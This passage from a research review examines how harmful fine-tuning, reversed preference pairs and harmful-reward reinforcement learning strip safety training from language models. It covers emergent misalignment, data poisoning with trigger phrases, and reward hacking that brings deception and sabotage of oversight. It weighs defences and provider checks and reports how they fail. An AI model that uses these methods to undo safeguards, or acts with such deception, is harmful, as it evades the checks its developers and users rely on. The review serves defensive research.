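The RL result is more surprising. A demonstration contains hundreds of words and may carry a malicious tone along with the bad advice, whereas a reward is a single number, which this grader gave for inaccuracy rather than malice. The team infers that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

They found such a representation in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. For RL, they could also read o3-mini's chain of thought, in which the model sometimes took on characters such as a "bad boy persona".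 SFT and RL may therefore produce the same internal pattern, but the autoencoder analysis compared versions of GPT-4o, so it is stronger evidence for SFT.

The starting model mattered more under RL than under SFT. The team repeated the experiments on "helpful-only" models, which had little or no training to refuse. These became about as misaligned as the safety-tuned models under SFT, but much more misaligned than them under RL. A likely reason is that the policy gradient can reinforce only what the model already writes, and a safety-tuned model writes malicious answers less often. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis. Safety training thus seems to give some protection against the spread of misalignment under RL, but not under SFT. The SFT and RL experiments used different models, so the absolute levels of misalignment can't be compared across the two methods.

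The length of training matters for both fine-tuning and RL. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning its task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept 93% of task performance on average. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment and incoherence both grew as RL continued, and the team reported results for the last mostly coherent version of each model.

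Rewarding bad advice is artificial, but models can also learn to cheat in more ordinary RL on real coding tasks. The OpenAI team studied such models and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, however, reported emergent misalignment from this kind of cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

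Training a model on its own answers isn't a reliable safeguard by itself. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models that behave well until a prompt resembles their training data. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 with inoculation prompting, which adds a request for bad behaviour to the training prompts. When that request appeared at test time, 11.7% of answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own text, and 21.8% if it had trained on another model's. Using the model's own text helped substantially with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

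None of these experiments shows whether a model attacked with a reward for harmful answers also becomes malicious in ordinary conversation. Kabir and Tiganj's wider tests come closest to showing this. On Llama, RL lowered accuracy on a test of social bias from 64.1% to 49.1% and on a test of truthfulness from 55.0% to 45.0%. On Qwen, it lowered them by only one and three points. SFT lowered both scores more on each model, but a model that has lost general ability will also do badly on such tests. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluations of emergent misalignment can mix up misalignment with lost general ability. They compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently.

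### Repair by further training

Some apparent repairs of emergent misalignment may reflect a change in how long the model's answers are. In the OpenAI study, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that such rapid recovery largely disappears when the harmful and harmless examples have answers of similar length. SFT had caused the misalignment in that GPT-4o model, so the result doesn't show whether the same treatment works after RL.

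In their study of reversed preference pairs, Zhang and colleagues tested the widest set of repairs for lost refusals. They damaged Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with six methods, then tried to repair each damaged version with each of the same methods, using 950 examples of safer and less safe answers from 19 categories of harm. The repairs added new weights and left the damaged ones frozen.

On Llama 3.1, DPO restored safety best except when the damage came from LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the original model. DPO also usually lowered general ability. It worked well after AdaLoRA, which is also an SFT method, so these results don't show that damage from imitation is always harder to repair. LoRA and QLoRA had weakened Llama 3.1's general ability more than the other methods had, and they may have changed more of the model in ways that DPO couldn't reverse, but nobody has tested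 this.

Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's different performance in attack and repair to the data. The refusals in the attack data followed a template, but the repair data contained many kinds of safe answer. A model trained to imitate these varied answers may learn surface wording, while DPO, which compares them with worse answers, may teach a more general preference for safety. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it changed the data and the direction of training together.

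Repair training can also make a model less safe. Gemma 2 had resisted every attack except ORPO, and the versions that were still mostly safe became less safe when repaired with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO. The same sometimes happened to versions of Llama 3.1 that DPO or the weakest SFT method had barely damaged. A developer who retrains a model as a precaution should therefore test it before and after.

In another experiment, the team attacked and repaired Llama 3.1 with ORPO for five rounds. Each attack was somewhat less effective than the one before, and each repair left the model somewhat less safe than the previous repair had. General ability declined modestly. Even successful repairs therefore didn't erase all traces of the attacks.

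### Reversing the reward

An obvious way to repair a model after harmful-reward RL is to run the same training with the scores reversed, so that refusals score highest. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 64 requests from their attack, on both the attacked Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had never had dedicated safety training.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Accuracy before | After |
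|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 29.1% | 0.4% | 74.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3, attacked with RL | 96.9% | 96.5% | 80.9% | 52.9% |

Training with the reversed reward made DeepSeek-R1-Distill safe and barely reduced its accuracy. The attacked Llama 3 stayed harmful after this training and lost much of its ability. Its rating for open-ended conversation also fell, from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10.

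Either of two figures reported for the repaired Llama 3 would mean the repair failed, but they can't both be right. If attack success, the share of answers given the top harm rating of 5, was 96.5%, the average rating must be at least 4.86, but the paper gives 4.67. If that average is right, attack success was at most 92%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training cannot restore a model after such an attack, but a shortage of refusals to reward may explain much of the failure. If the repair used groups of four answers, as the attack on Llama 3 did, and every request had the average success rate, about 88% of the attacked model's groups would contain only fully harmful answers and give GRPO nothing to learn from. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the figure would be under 1%.

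The attack had succeeded despite a similar problem in reverse, since the original Llama 3 almost never complied. But the original model's average harm rating of 1.15 was slightly further from the end of the scale than the attacked model's 4.96, so it probably gave more partly compliant answers for the reward to build on. A lack of training signal also can't fully explain what went wrong, because the fall in accuracy shows that the repair run changed the model a great deal. Unsuitable settings might have caused that fall, as higher learning rates did in the attack.

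Models attacked with RL can still learn from a new reward. Kabir and Tiganj trained their attacked models for 50 more RL steps, rewarding them for admitting when a request was impossible. The rate of accepting invented names fell from 97.0% to 2.0% on Llama and from 98.8% to 78.8% on Qwen, but compliance with harmful requests fell by only 5 points on Llama and 1 point on Qwen. An attempt to restore refusals might work better if it began with SFT on a few written refusals, so that the model would produce some refusals for the reward to reinforce.

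Liu and colleagues also didn't test the reversed reward on their SFT-attacked Llama 3, which gave fully harmful answers 84.3% of the time. By the same calculation, only about half of its groups would have contained nothing but fully harmful answers, so the repair might have worked better, but because the attack succeeded less often rather than because SFT does a different kind of damage. A fair comparison would attack one model with both methods until they succeeded equally often, then apply the same repair to both versions. Without that comparison, the failed repair is not evidence that damage from RL is harder to undo than damage from SFT. Kabir and Tiganj got the opposite result when they tried to restore the refusal direction, with some recovery after RL and none after SFT.

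## Whether defences against harmful demonstrations hold against harmful feedback

Repairing a damaged model often fails or removes much of its ability, so many researchers try to limit the damage instead. Before publishing a model's weights or opening the model to customers, a developer can give it extra training meant to make later harmful training less effective. A provider that keeps the weights can also correct them after a customer's training run. Researchers designed most of these defences to counter harmful demonstrations. Two teams have since tested six of them against harmful-reward RL: RepNoise, Booster, CTRAP, SEAM, T-Vaccine and SafeLoRA.

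### How the six defences work

RepNoise, short for representation noising, tries to remove harmful information from the model. It pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). Other parts of its loss make harmful answers less likely and protect performance on harmless text. If the method works, little harmful knowledge is left for fine-tuning to recover. Its creators reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

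Booster rehearses the attack. At each step of the developer's training, it simulates one step of SFT on harmful answers and measures how far the loss on those answers falls. If h(w) is that loss at weights w, and g is its gradient, then

Booster loss = loss on safe answers + λ × (h(w) − h(w′)), where w′ = w − α × g/‖g‖

Here α is the length of the simulated step and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the two-answer example, a simulated step that raised compliance from 1% to 5% would lower the harmful loss from 4.6 to 3.0, so the penalty would be 1.6λ. The penalty shrinks only if training moves the model to weights from which a step of the same length lowers the harmful loss by less.

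CTRAP, or Collapse Trap, makes a successful attack useless instead of trying to block it. The developer trains the model so that updates in a harmful direction also ruin its general language ability, for example by making it repeat a fixed, meaningless word. Ordinary fine-tuning should not trigger the trap.

SEAM also makes the attack reduce the model's general ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the main term in SEAM's training objective as the cosine similarity between two gradients, one for the loss on harmful answers and one for the loss on ordinary helpful answers. SEAM trains the model to push this similarity towards −1, where the gradients point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step that makes harmful answers more likely then makes good ordinary answers less likely.

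T-Vaccine is a version of an earlier method called Vaccine. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains that Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations in the attention layers during safety training. The model has to learn to refuse despite the disturbance, which should help its refusals survive the shifts that fine-tuning causes. T-Vaccine disturbs only the layers that matter most for safety.

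The provider applies SafeLoRA after the customer's training. It projects the change that fine-tuning made to the weights onto a set of directions that the provider considers safe, and discards the rest. It can't protect published weights, because the attacker keeps the final model and has no reason to apply SafeLoRA.

RepNoise, Booster, CTRAP and SEAM all train against written harmful answers, so they are designed for attacks that push the model towards similar text. T-Vaccine is less specific, because it protects against disturbances to the model's representations, which many kinds of training could cause. SafeLoRA relies only on how the weights changed, regardless of the cause.

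A defence that assumes fixed answers may still hold against RL. RL's update for a rewarded harmful answer is a multiple of the SFT update, so a defence that weakens one should weaken the other. But in RL the model writes its own harmful answers, which may differ from those the developer used to build the defence. GRPO also gives some answers negative weights, which in every group add up to the same size as the positive ones. A defence that makes it hard to train a model towards harmful text could therefore still leave it easy to train the model away from refusing.

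### Four defences under RL

Feng and colleagues applied RepNoise, Booster, CTRAP and SEAM to the three models from their comparison of SFT and RL. They then attacked each protected model with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, which samples one answer per request and compares its score with scores across the whole batch. These are the shares of harmful answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the StrongREJECT requests.

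| Defence | Before the attack | PPO | GRPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 72.8% | 78.6% | 70.0% | 79.9% |
| RepNoise | 1.9% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 85.0% |
| SEAM | 6.1% | 70.9% | 71.9% | 66.1% | 61.7% |
| CTRAP | 0.0% | 76.7% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Booster | 0.0% | 70.9% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

None of the four defences kept the model safe. Booster helped most, lowering the figure by 21 to 30 points under three of the algorithms, but made almost no difference under PPO. The pattern was similar across all three models and both sets of test requests. The 24 results average 62.9% with no defence, 61.7% with RepNoise, 56.6% with SEAM, 55.4% with CTRAP and 52.8% with Booster. Feng and colleagues tracked harmfulness during training and found that the protection disappeared within 50 steps.

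The share of harmful answers is an incomplete measure for CTRAP and SEAM, which aim to make an attacked model incompetent. A judge also rated how useful each StrongREJECT answer was for the harmful purpose. CTRAP had some effect on this rating. After the GRPO attack, its model averaged 6.4 out of 10, compared with 9.0 for the unprotected model. In one sample answer from an attacked CTRAP model, the word "error" appears in place of other words, as if the trap had partly worked, but the answer is still readable. SEAM's model averaged 9.3, so its answers were at least as useful as the unprotected model's.

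The defences themselves caused some of the loss in competence. Before any harmful training, CTRAP had lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test, from 57.2% to 27.6%. SEAM had cut the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 89.4% to 36.4% and slightly raised its share of harmful answers. Feng and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and such poor results before the attack suggest that those settings didn't suit this model.

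Neither the paper nor its appendices report what happens when these protected models undergo harmful SFT alone, so the experiment also can't show whether RL was the reason the defences failed. If SFT had also raised the RepNoise model to about 75%, RepNoise would be a weak defence for Qwen2.5-7B, whatever the attacker's method. The table shows that the four defences failed against RL, but they might fail against harmful demonstrations too.

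### T-Vaccine and SafeLoRA under both attacks

Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against T-Vaccine and SafeLoRA, using Llama 3. They tested T-Vaccine both with their usual set of 64 dangerous requests and with a dataset that mixed 100 harmful examples with 900 harmless ones.

| Attack data | Change in SFT attack success | Change in RL attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 dangerous requests | −14.7 points | −6.7 points |
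| 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples | −6.0 points | +0.8 points |

T-Vaccine lowered the rate by more percentage points for SFT than for RL in both cases, but this comparison is misleading because RL started so close to 100%. If the attacks on the 64 requests started from the rates in the main experiment, T-Vaccine lowered SFT from 84.3% to about 70% and RL from 96.9% to about 90%. The odds of a fully harmful answer then fell from 5.4 to 2.3 under SFT, a factor of 2.3, and from 31 to 9 under RL, a factor of 3.4. Measured by odds, T-Vaccine worked slightly better against RL. Both attacked models still gave fully harmful answers most of the time.

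The evidence of a difference is clearer on the mixed dataset, where T-Vaccine had no measurable benefit against RL. But a rise of 0.8 points on 820 test requests could easily be chance, and the benefit against SFT was small.

Liu and colleagues tested SafeLoRA with two rules for choosing which parts of the weight change to project, and measured the average harm rating on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Setting | After SFT | After RL |
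|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.81 | 4.96 |
| SafeLoRA, weaker setting | 4.49 | 4.68 |
| SafeLoRA, stronger setting | 3.12 | 3.33 |

SafeLoRA's stronger setting lowered the rating by 1.69 after SFT and by 1.63 after RL. Liu and colleagues conclude that both defences are substantially less effective against RL, but a difference of 0.06 on a five-point scale doesn't support this for SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA's design would also suggest nearly equal protection, since it acts on the weight change regardless of the kind of training that produced it.

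SafeLoRA raised the attacked SFT model's average accuracy from 66.1% to 72.5%, probably because the part of the weight change it discarded included some of the damage that SFT had done to general ability. The attacked RL model had little such damage to undo, and its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.6%. Both models' ratings stayed above 3, so SafeLoRA reduced the harm without restoring the original model's refusals.

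### Defences that fail against SFT as well

The failures against RL would be more informative about feedback if the same defences held reliably against demonstrations, but RepNoise does not. In their study of durability, Qi and colleagues repeated RepNoise's original evaluation with the same protected model, code, data and settings, changing only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled. The original code had used a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Over five runs with different random orders, the attack sometimes succeeded.

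Qi and colleagues found that the results could also change greatly with a different implementation of the same training procedure, a slight change in the attacker's settings or a new prompt format at test time. They reached similar conclusions about Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced. TAR's creators had tested it against 28 attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning. TAR rehearses attacks many steps long, whereas Booster rehearses a single step.

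An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, reports that a stronger fine-tuning attack defeats the method and that the method's success depends heavily on the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested RepNoise against a single attack with three seeds and found harmful scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9. The scores for the paper's own method, BECON, stayed between 24.6 and 27.5, so a test using only the first seed would have made RepNoise look like the better defence.

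Other defences share this weakness. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for effective settings for each combination of attack and model. Defences that developers apply before release largely failed. Combining defences doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combined two such defences on a Llama 2 model and found a trade-off.

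RepNoise's failure under RL may have nothing to do with rewards. Feng and colleagues used RepNoise on models other than the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues examined, with different training code and settings, and changes of this kind can defeat RepNoise even when the attacker uses SFT. The same explanation could apply to Booster, CTRAP and SEAM, although Qi and colleagues didn't test them.

Qi and colleagues accept that a defence may make attacks harder without stopping the most determined attacker, but they ask developers to claim only what they have tested. They compare such defences to household safes, which can be certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. If a defence has been tested only against SFT on harmful answers, its developers should not claim that it resists harmful feedback.

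### TokenBuncher and the need for varied answers

Feng and colleagues also built TokenBuncher, a defence specifically against RL. It trains the model to give nearly the same refusal every time, so that an attacker's scorer has no meaningful differences to reward.

The measure of variety is the entropy H, the sum of −p(y) log p(y) over all possible answers, which is zero if the model always gives the same one. Feng and colleagues prove that

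size of the policy gradient ≤ C × √H

The proof starts from the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The gradient of log p(y) with respect to these scores is a list with 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for every other answer, minus the list of probabilities. The average squared length of this difference is 1 − Σp(y)², which is the chance that two independently sampled answers differ. That chance is never larger than H. Multiplying its square root by the largest possible weight on an answer, and by a limit on how strongly the model's parameters affect the scores, gives the bound.

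In the two-answer example, a model that complies 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.056. If training lowers compliance to 0.01%, the entropy falls to 0.001. The bound then becomes about seven times smaller, but the actual push from RL becomes 99 times smaller, so in this case the protection is much stronger than the bound guarantees.

The constant C in the bound grows with the largest possible reward, so an attacker can raise the bound by scaling up the rewards, unless the algorithm rescales them as GRPO does. Feng and colleagues' claim that learning stalls whatever the size of the reward is strictly true only when the entropy is exactly zero. The proof also assumes that the model is still close to its starting point, so it covers the beginning of an attack and doesn't rule out a slow one.

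Feng and colleagues first tried to lower entropy directly by adding it to the training loss for a set of harmful requests. After a GRPO attack, Qwen2.5-7B with this defence still gave harmful answers to 42.5% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 78.6% without it. The low entropy hadn't generalised to all the attacker's requests, so the model still wrote some harmful answers for RL to reinforce.

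TokenBuncher therefore uses RL for the defence as well. It rewards the model for lower-entropy answers to harmful requests and for staying close to the original model's answers on ordinary ones. Because the model keeps generating new answers during this training, the defence reaches rare answers that a fixed dataset would miss.

A second part of the method, the Token Noiser, covers the case where an attacker does begin to shift the model. Lowering the entropy gives one next word almost all the probability, but the remaining words keep their relative order. If an attack lowers the favoured word's probability, sensible harmful continuations are still the next most likely. The Token Noiser scrambles this order by spreading a small share of the probability randomly over the unlikely words. An attack then amplifies the noise and makes the model produce gibberish.

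### How well TokenBuncher works and what it costs

Feng and colleagues tested TokenBuncher against the same four RL algorithms, on the same three models and two test sets. They report an average harmful score of 0.28%. The 24 results in their table average 0.60%, but both figures are far below the 62.9% for unprotected models. The defence also held when they made the attack on Qwen2.5-7B five times as long. In that test, 1.9% of the StrongREJECT answers were harmful.

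On Qwen2.5-7B, the noise contributed little to this result under the standard attack. The model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the StrongREJECT requests without the noise and 0.3% with it. The noise mattered much more when Feng and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about the defence and also rewarded varied answers. The share of harmful answers then rose to 71.9% without the noise but only to 1.6% with it. The noise also lowered the attacked model's accuracy on dangerous specialist questions from 46.7% to 8.0%.

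Protection reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary ability very little, and far less than the other defences did. The last column below shows how often the model answered harmless requests in XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

| Defence, before any attack | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% | 98.4% |
| RepNoise | 77.0% | 66.8% | 50.2% | 44.4% |
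| SEAM | 36.4% | 38.6% | 47.1% | 59.6% |
| CTRAP | 60.2% | 45.0% | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Booster | 69.0% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 75.6% |
| TokenBuncher | 87.6% | 72.8% | 56.1% | 96.0% |

Scores on a test of creative writing and thinking, where variety matters, also stayed close to the original model's. On Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary SFT and RL on arithmetic and mathematics improved the protected model about as much as the unprotected one, so honest customers could still train it. The protection survived that training, and under 1% of answers were harmful after a later RL attack.

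TokenBuncher was weaker when the attacker's requests didn't resemble those in the developer's data. Feng and colleagues trained it on 10,000 unsafe requests from one dataset, then attacked with requests from another. Plain questions, slang and misspellings made little difference. Requests framed as role-play or invented scenarios raised the harmful share to 13.5% on HarmBench and 14.1% on StrongREJECT. Both were far below the unprotected model's 45.0% and 78.6%. Adding a tenth of the unfamiliar requests to the defence's training data brought the protected model back to 0.5% or less on both benchmarks. But a developer can add only the kinds of request that somebody has thought of, and can't update weights that are already public.

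Feng and colleagues also tried two attacks in which only a tenth of the training data was harmful. One mixed dangerous requests with ordinary mathematics problems, and the other rewarded harmful answers only when a trigger phrase was present. In both cases, under 1% of the answers were harmful. These runs resemble poisoned feedback, but the attacker set the rewards directly, so they don't show what happens when poisoned preference labels corrupt a developer's reward model, as in the experiments by Rando and Tramèr.

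TokenBuncher's results warrant the same caution as RepNoise's early ones. Feng and colleagues tested their own defence, and their tables don't show how much the results vary between random seeds. They also expect attackers to find better methods, and warn against treating TokenBuncher as a complete solution.

### Whether TokenBuncher would stop SFT or preference pairs

SFT and DPO train on text supplied in the dataset, so they don't need the model's own answers to vary. Suppose a defence lowers the starting rate of compliance in the two-answer example from 1% to 0.01%, and the attacker then trains until the model complies half the time. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of training speed, with β = 0.1 for DPO, and a reward gap of 1 and no KL penalty for RL. In one unit of time, a push of strength 1 raises the log-odds of compliance by 1.

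| Training | Time from 1% | Time from 0.01% | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on harmful demonstrations | 5.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 times |
| DPO on reversed pairs | 104 | 243 | 2.3 times |
| RL with a harmful reward | 108 | 10,017 | 93 times |

The defence makes RL impractical here but barely delays SFT or DPO. The noise could still spoil the results of SFT or DPO, but low entropy alone would not.

Feng and colleagues tested TokenBuncher against SFT followed by RL, but didn't report a test against SFT alone. The combined attack could make the protected model more harmful, but the model's mathematical ability declined with more SFT. When they added SEAM's main loss term to TokenBuncher, even a small amount of SFT caused a large loss of ability. They concede that current defences against SFT are imperfect and that an attacker can still get harmful-sounding answers from a degraded model.

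SEAM alone failed against RL, but it may complement TokenBuncher. TokenBuncher removes the variety that RL needs, and SEAM penalises imitation of harmful demonstrations. A developer about to publish weights would need both kinds of protection, because the attacker chooses the training method. Other teams still need to test the combined defence, especially since SEAM alone badly damaged these models' ordinary abilities.

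These two studies also didn't test reversed preference pairs against a protected model. Liu and colleagues tested DPO only on an unprotected model. Feng and colleagues trained a protected model with DPO, but they used ordinary preference data to check that later safety training wouldn't weaken TokenBuncher. A 2024 study by Rosati and colleagues, *Defending Against Reverse Preference Attacks Is Difficult*, is more relevant to this question. Feng and colleagues cite its preliminary experiments as evidence that RL readily gets past existing defences.

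Judging by their loss functions, DPO and ORPO would probably test these defences differently. ORPO relies largely on imitation, so a defence that reliably stopped SFT should also stop much of ORPO's effect. DPO trains on fixed harmful text, as Booster and SEAM assume, but it also pushes the model away from refusals, and neither defence trains against that push. TokenBuncher's noise might help against DPO, because some of the probability taken from the refusal could go to random words. An experiment could check these predictions by attacking the same protected model with SFT, DPO, ORPO and RL over several seeds, with each attack tuned to be equally successful on the unprotected model.

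## What a fine-tuning provider can check

A company that trains models for customers can check more than a developer that publishes weights. It can inspect what the customer submits, monitor the training run and test the model before anyone uses it. How much it can learn from the submission depends on the kind of training.

| Customer's training | What the provider receives | What it can look for |
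|---|---|---|
| SFT | Requests and written answers | Harmful answers |
| Preference training | Requests, two answers to each and a label | Labels that favour the more harmful answer |
| RL with the customer's own scorer | Requests and scores | High scores for answers known to be harmful |

### Filtering demonstrations

Harmful demonstrations contain harmful text, which a moderation model can detect in the upload. Huang's *Responsible Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* contrasts this with ordinary data poisoning, where the assumption is that nobody can separate the bad examples from the good ones. A moderation model from 2023 missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

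A filter with these error rates is better at judging a whole upload than a single example. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 examples a customer uploads are harmful. The filter would flag about 81 examples, compared with 36 in a harmless upload of the same size, so the count alone would look suspicious. But more than two-fifths of the flagged examples in the first upload would be harmless.

The provider also can't reject an upload because of one flag. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, recommends starting with 50 examples. If the filter's errors are independent, a harmless upload of that size has an 84% chance of containing at least one flagged example.

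OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, released in October 2025, gives newer scores of between 43.6% and 52.2% for three classifiers built for safety work. The test counts a classifier as correct on a text only if it gets every policy right. With seven policies, a classifier that was right 90% of the time on each would score only 48%. The texts also weren't fine-tuning data, so the scores don't show that filters have got worse since 2023.

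*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tests an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. The agent caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, and some of the jobs it caught had passed both a content filter and a safety test. But if one job in a thousand were adversarial, about 95% of the agent's alarms would be false. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each led to a human review, but much less so if each cancelled a job.

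A provider can also act during training. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that filters can miss harmful content when they judge each example as a whole. Their defence compares how likely each word is under a safe model and a deliberately unsafe one, and suppresses learning on words that are likely only under the unsafe model. On one set of plain harmful demonstrations, it cut the attack success rate from 88–95% to 2–4% across three models. Scores on an ordinary summarising task fell by one to three points. The defence is designed for SFT, and the experiments don't cover preference pairs or rewards.

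### Checking preference labels

A preference pair about a dangerous request usually contains a harmful answer and a refusal, whichever one is labelled as preferred. A filter that checks only the text and ignores the labels would be as likely to flag a safety dataset as one with the labels reversed. A provider that rejected both would turn away customers who were trying to make their models safer.

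The filter becomes more useful if it also considers which answer is labeled as preferred. The provider could run the 2023 moderation model on both answers and flag a pair only when the preferred answer looks harmful and the rejected one looks safe. If the model's errors on the two answers are independent, this check would catch 89% of reversed pairs and wrongly flag only 0.3% of correctly labeled ones, since a false flag requires errors on both answers. Reversed labels may therefore be no harder to find than harmful demonstrations when openly harmful answers are paired with clear refusals.

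Many pairs in real pools are less obvious. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, even a reward model trained on clean labels agreed with the raters only 73% of the time. If a provider used such a model to look for 300 reversed labels among 10,000, the model would disagree with about 219 of the reversed labels and about 2,600 of the honest ones, so over 90% of the flagged labels would be honest.

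Baumgärtner and colleagues consider their poisoned pairs hard to detect. The answers that promoted a company or group closely resembled the raters' preferred answers in wording and meaning. Testing the reward model on honest pairs didn't reveal the poison either, since its accuracy was 71.8% with or without the poison on one dataset, and 72.7% and 72.6% on the other. Openly harmful answers would stand out more than promotional ones, so this result applies best to subtle harm.

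They suggest using separate sources of data for SFT and for the reward model. They tested this by using a clean reward model to select among answers from a poisoned language model. The selected answers rarely contained the attacker's message until most of the available answers did. This was only a simulation, since they didn't train the language model on the selected answers. The idea also doesn't help with DPO, where the customer's pairs are the only source of preferences.

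Wang and colleagues tried removing the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, expecting bad labels to be harder for a reward model to fit. Their attack had lengthened the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens, and the filter shortened it to 77. However, the language model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0% after filtering. This may be because honest labels on difficult safety questions also have a high loss, so the filter also removed some of the most informative examples.

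### Probing a reward function with Bait

In RL, the customer's scorer may run on the customer's own computers, in which case the provider sees the scores but not the rule behind them. The provider can't identify harmful training from the requests alone, because honest safety training uses dangerous requests too. It could check whether harmful answers get high scores, but a safety-tuned model writes few harmful answers at first, so many early groups of answers would contain none to check.

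Bait, the defence that Huang and colleagues propose in the paper of that name, supplies the missing harmful answers. The provider first trains a separate "bait model" to answer dangerous requests harmfully. In the customer's run, each request gets a group of 24 answers, and the provider replaces six of the customer model's answers with bait. It sends the whole group to the customer's scorer without revealing which answers are bait, then calculates

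reward divergence = average score of the bait answers − average score of the other answers

If the result is zero or higher, the provider treats the reward as harmful and reverses the sign of every score in the group. It then trains on the customer model's own answers and leaves out the bait.

In the earlier GRPO example, three refusals scored 0 and got weights of −0.58, while one compliant answer scored 1 and got 1.73. Suppose the provider adds two bait answers and the scorer gives each of them 1. The divergence is the bait answers' score minus the mean score of the original four, or 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the provider reverses the scores. The refusals now get 0.58 and the compliant answer −1.73, so training on the attacker's reversed scores teaches the model to refuse.

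Huang and colleagues report that, throughout training, the detector missed under 10% of the groups with a harmful reward. Its false alarm rate on ordinary tasks started at about 75% and fell as training went on. They don't give a single accuracy figure.

The early false alarms on ordinary tasks did little damage because reversing a group of zero scores changes nothing. At first, both the customer's model and the bait model failed nearly every task and scored 0, so the divergence was zero, which counted as an alarm. Once the customer's model started to succeed, its average score rose above the bait model's and the alarms became rarer.

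In the main tests, a fifth of the requests were dangerous and the rest came from an ordinary task. The ordinary tasks were a card game that requires arithmetic, household chores in a simulated home, and shopping on a simulated website. The harm score is a judge model's average rating, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model and ordinary task | Harm score, no defence | Harm score, Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Bait |
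|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, card game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, card game | 37.1 | 9.5 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, card game | 13.9 | 8.4 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, card game | 11.2 | 7.0 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, household chores | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a harm score of 6.75 before training, so Bait prevented practically all of the increase on that model. It also worked when the dangerous requests came from datasets that the provider hadn't used to build the bait model. The shopping result is much less certain, because the harm score of 22.0 has a reported spread of 14 points either way. Bait lowered task accuracy in ordinary training by one point at most.

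Bait made each training step 3.8% slower and used 46.7% more GPU memory, mostly because the bait model has to run alongside the customer's. The provider must also build a harmful model and keep it secure.

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how often the detector can miss a harmful reward:

chance of a miss ≤ 2 × exp(−m × d² / (2C²))

Here m is the smaller of the number of bait answers and the number of other answers, d is the expected divergence, and C is the highest possible score. With six bait answers and an expected divergence of 70% of the maximum, the limit is 46%. Even with the largest possible divergence, it is 10%. The detector did better than this in the experiments, so the evidence for Bait comes from them rather than the proof.

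The team also tested Bait against an attacker who knew about it. The harm score stayed at 6.2 with six bait answers but rose to 13.7 with only one. One had been enough against the ordinary attack, so a provider that used just one because of that result would be less well protected against an attacker who knows about Bait.

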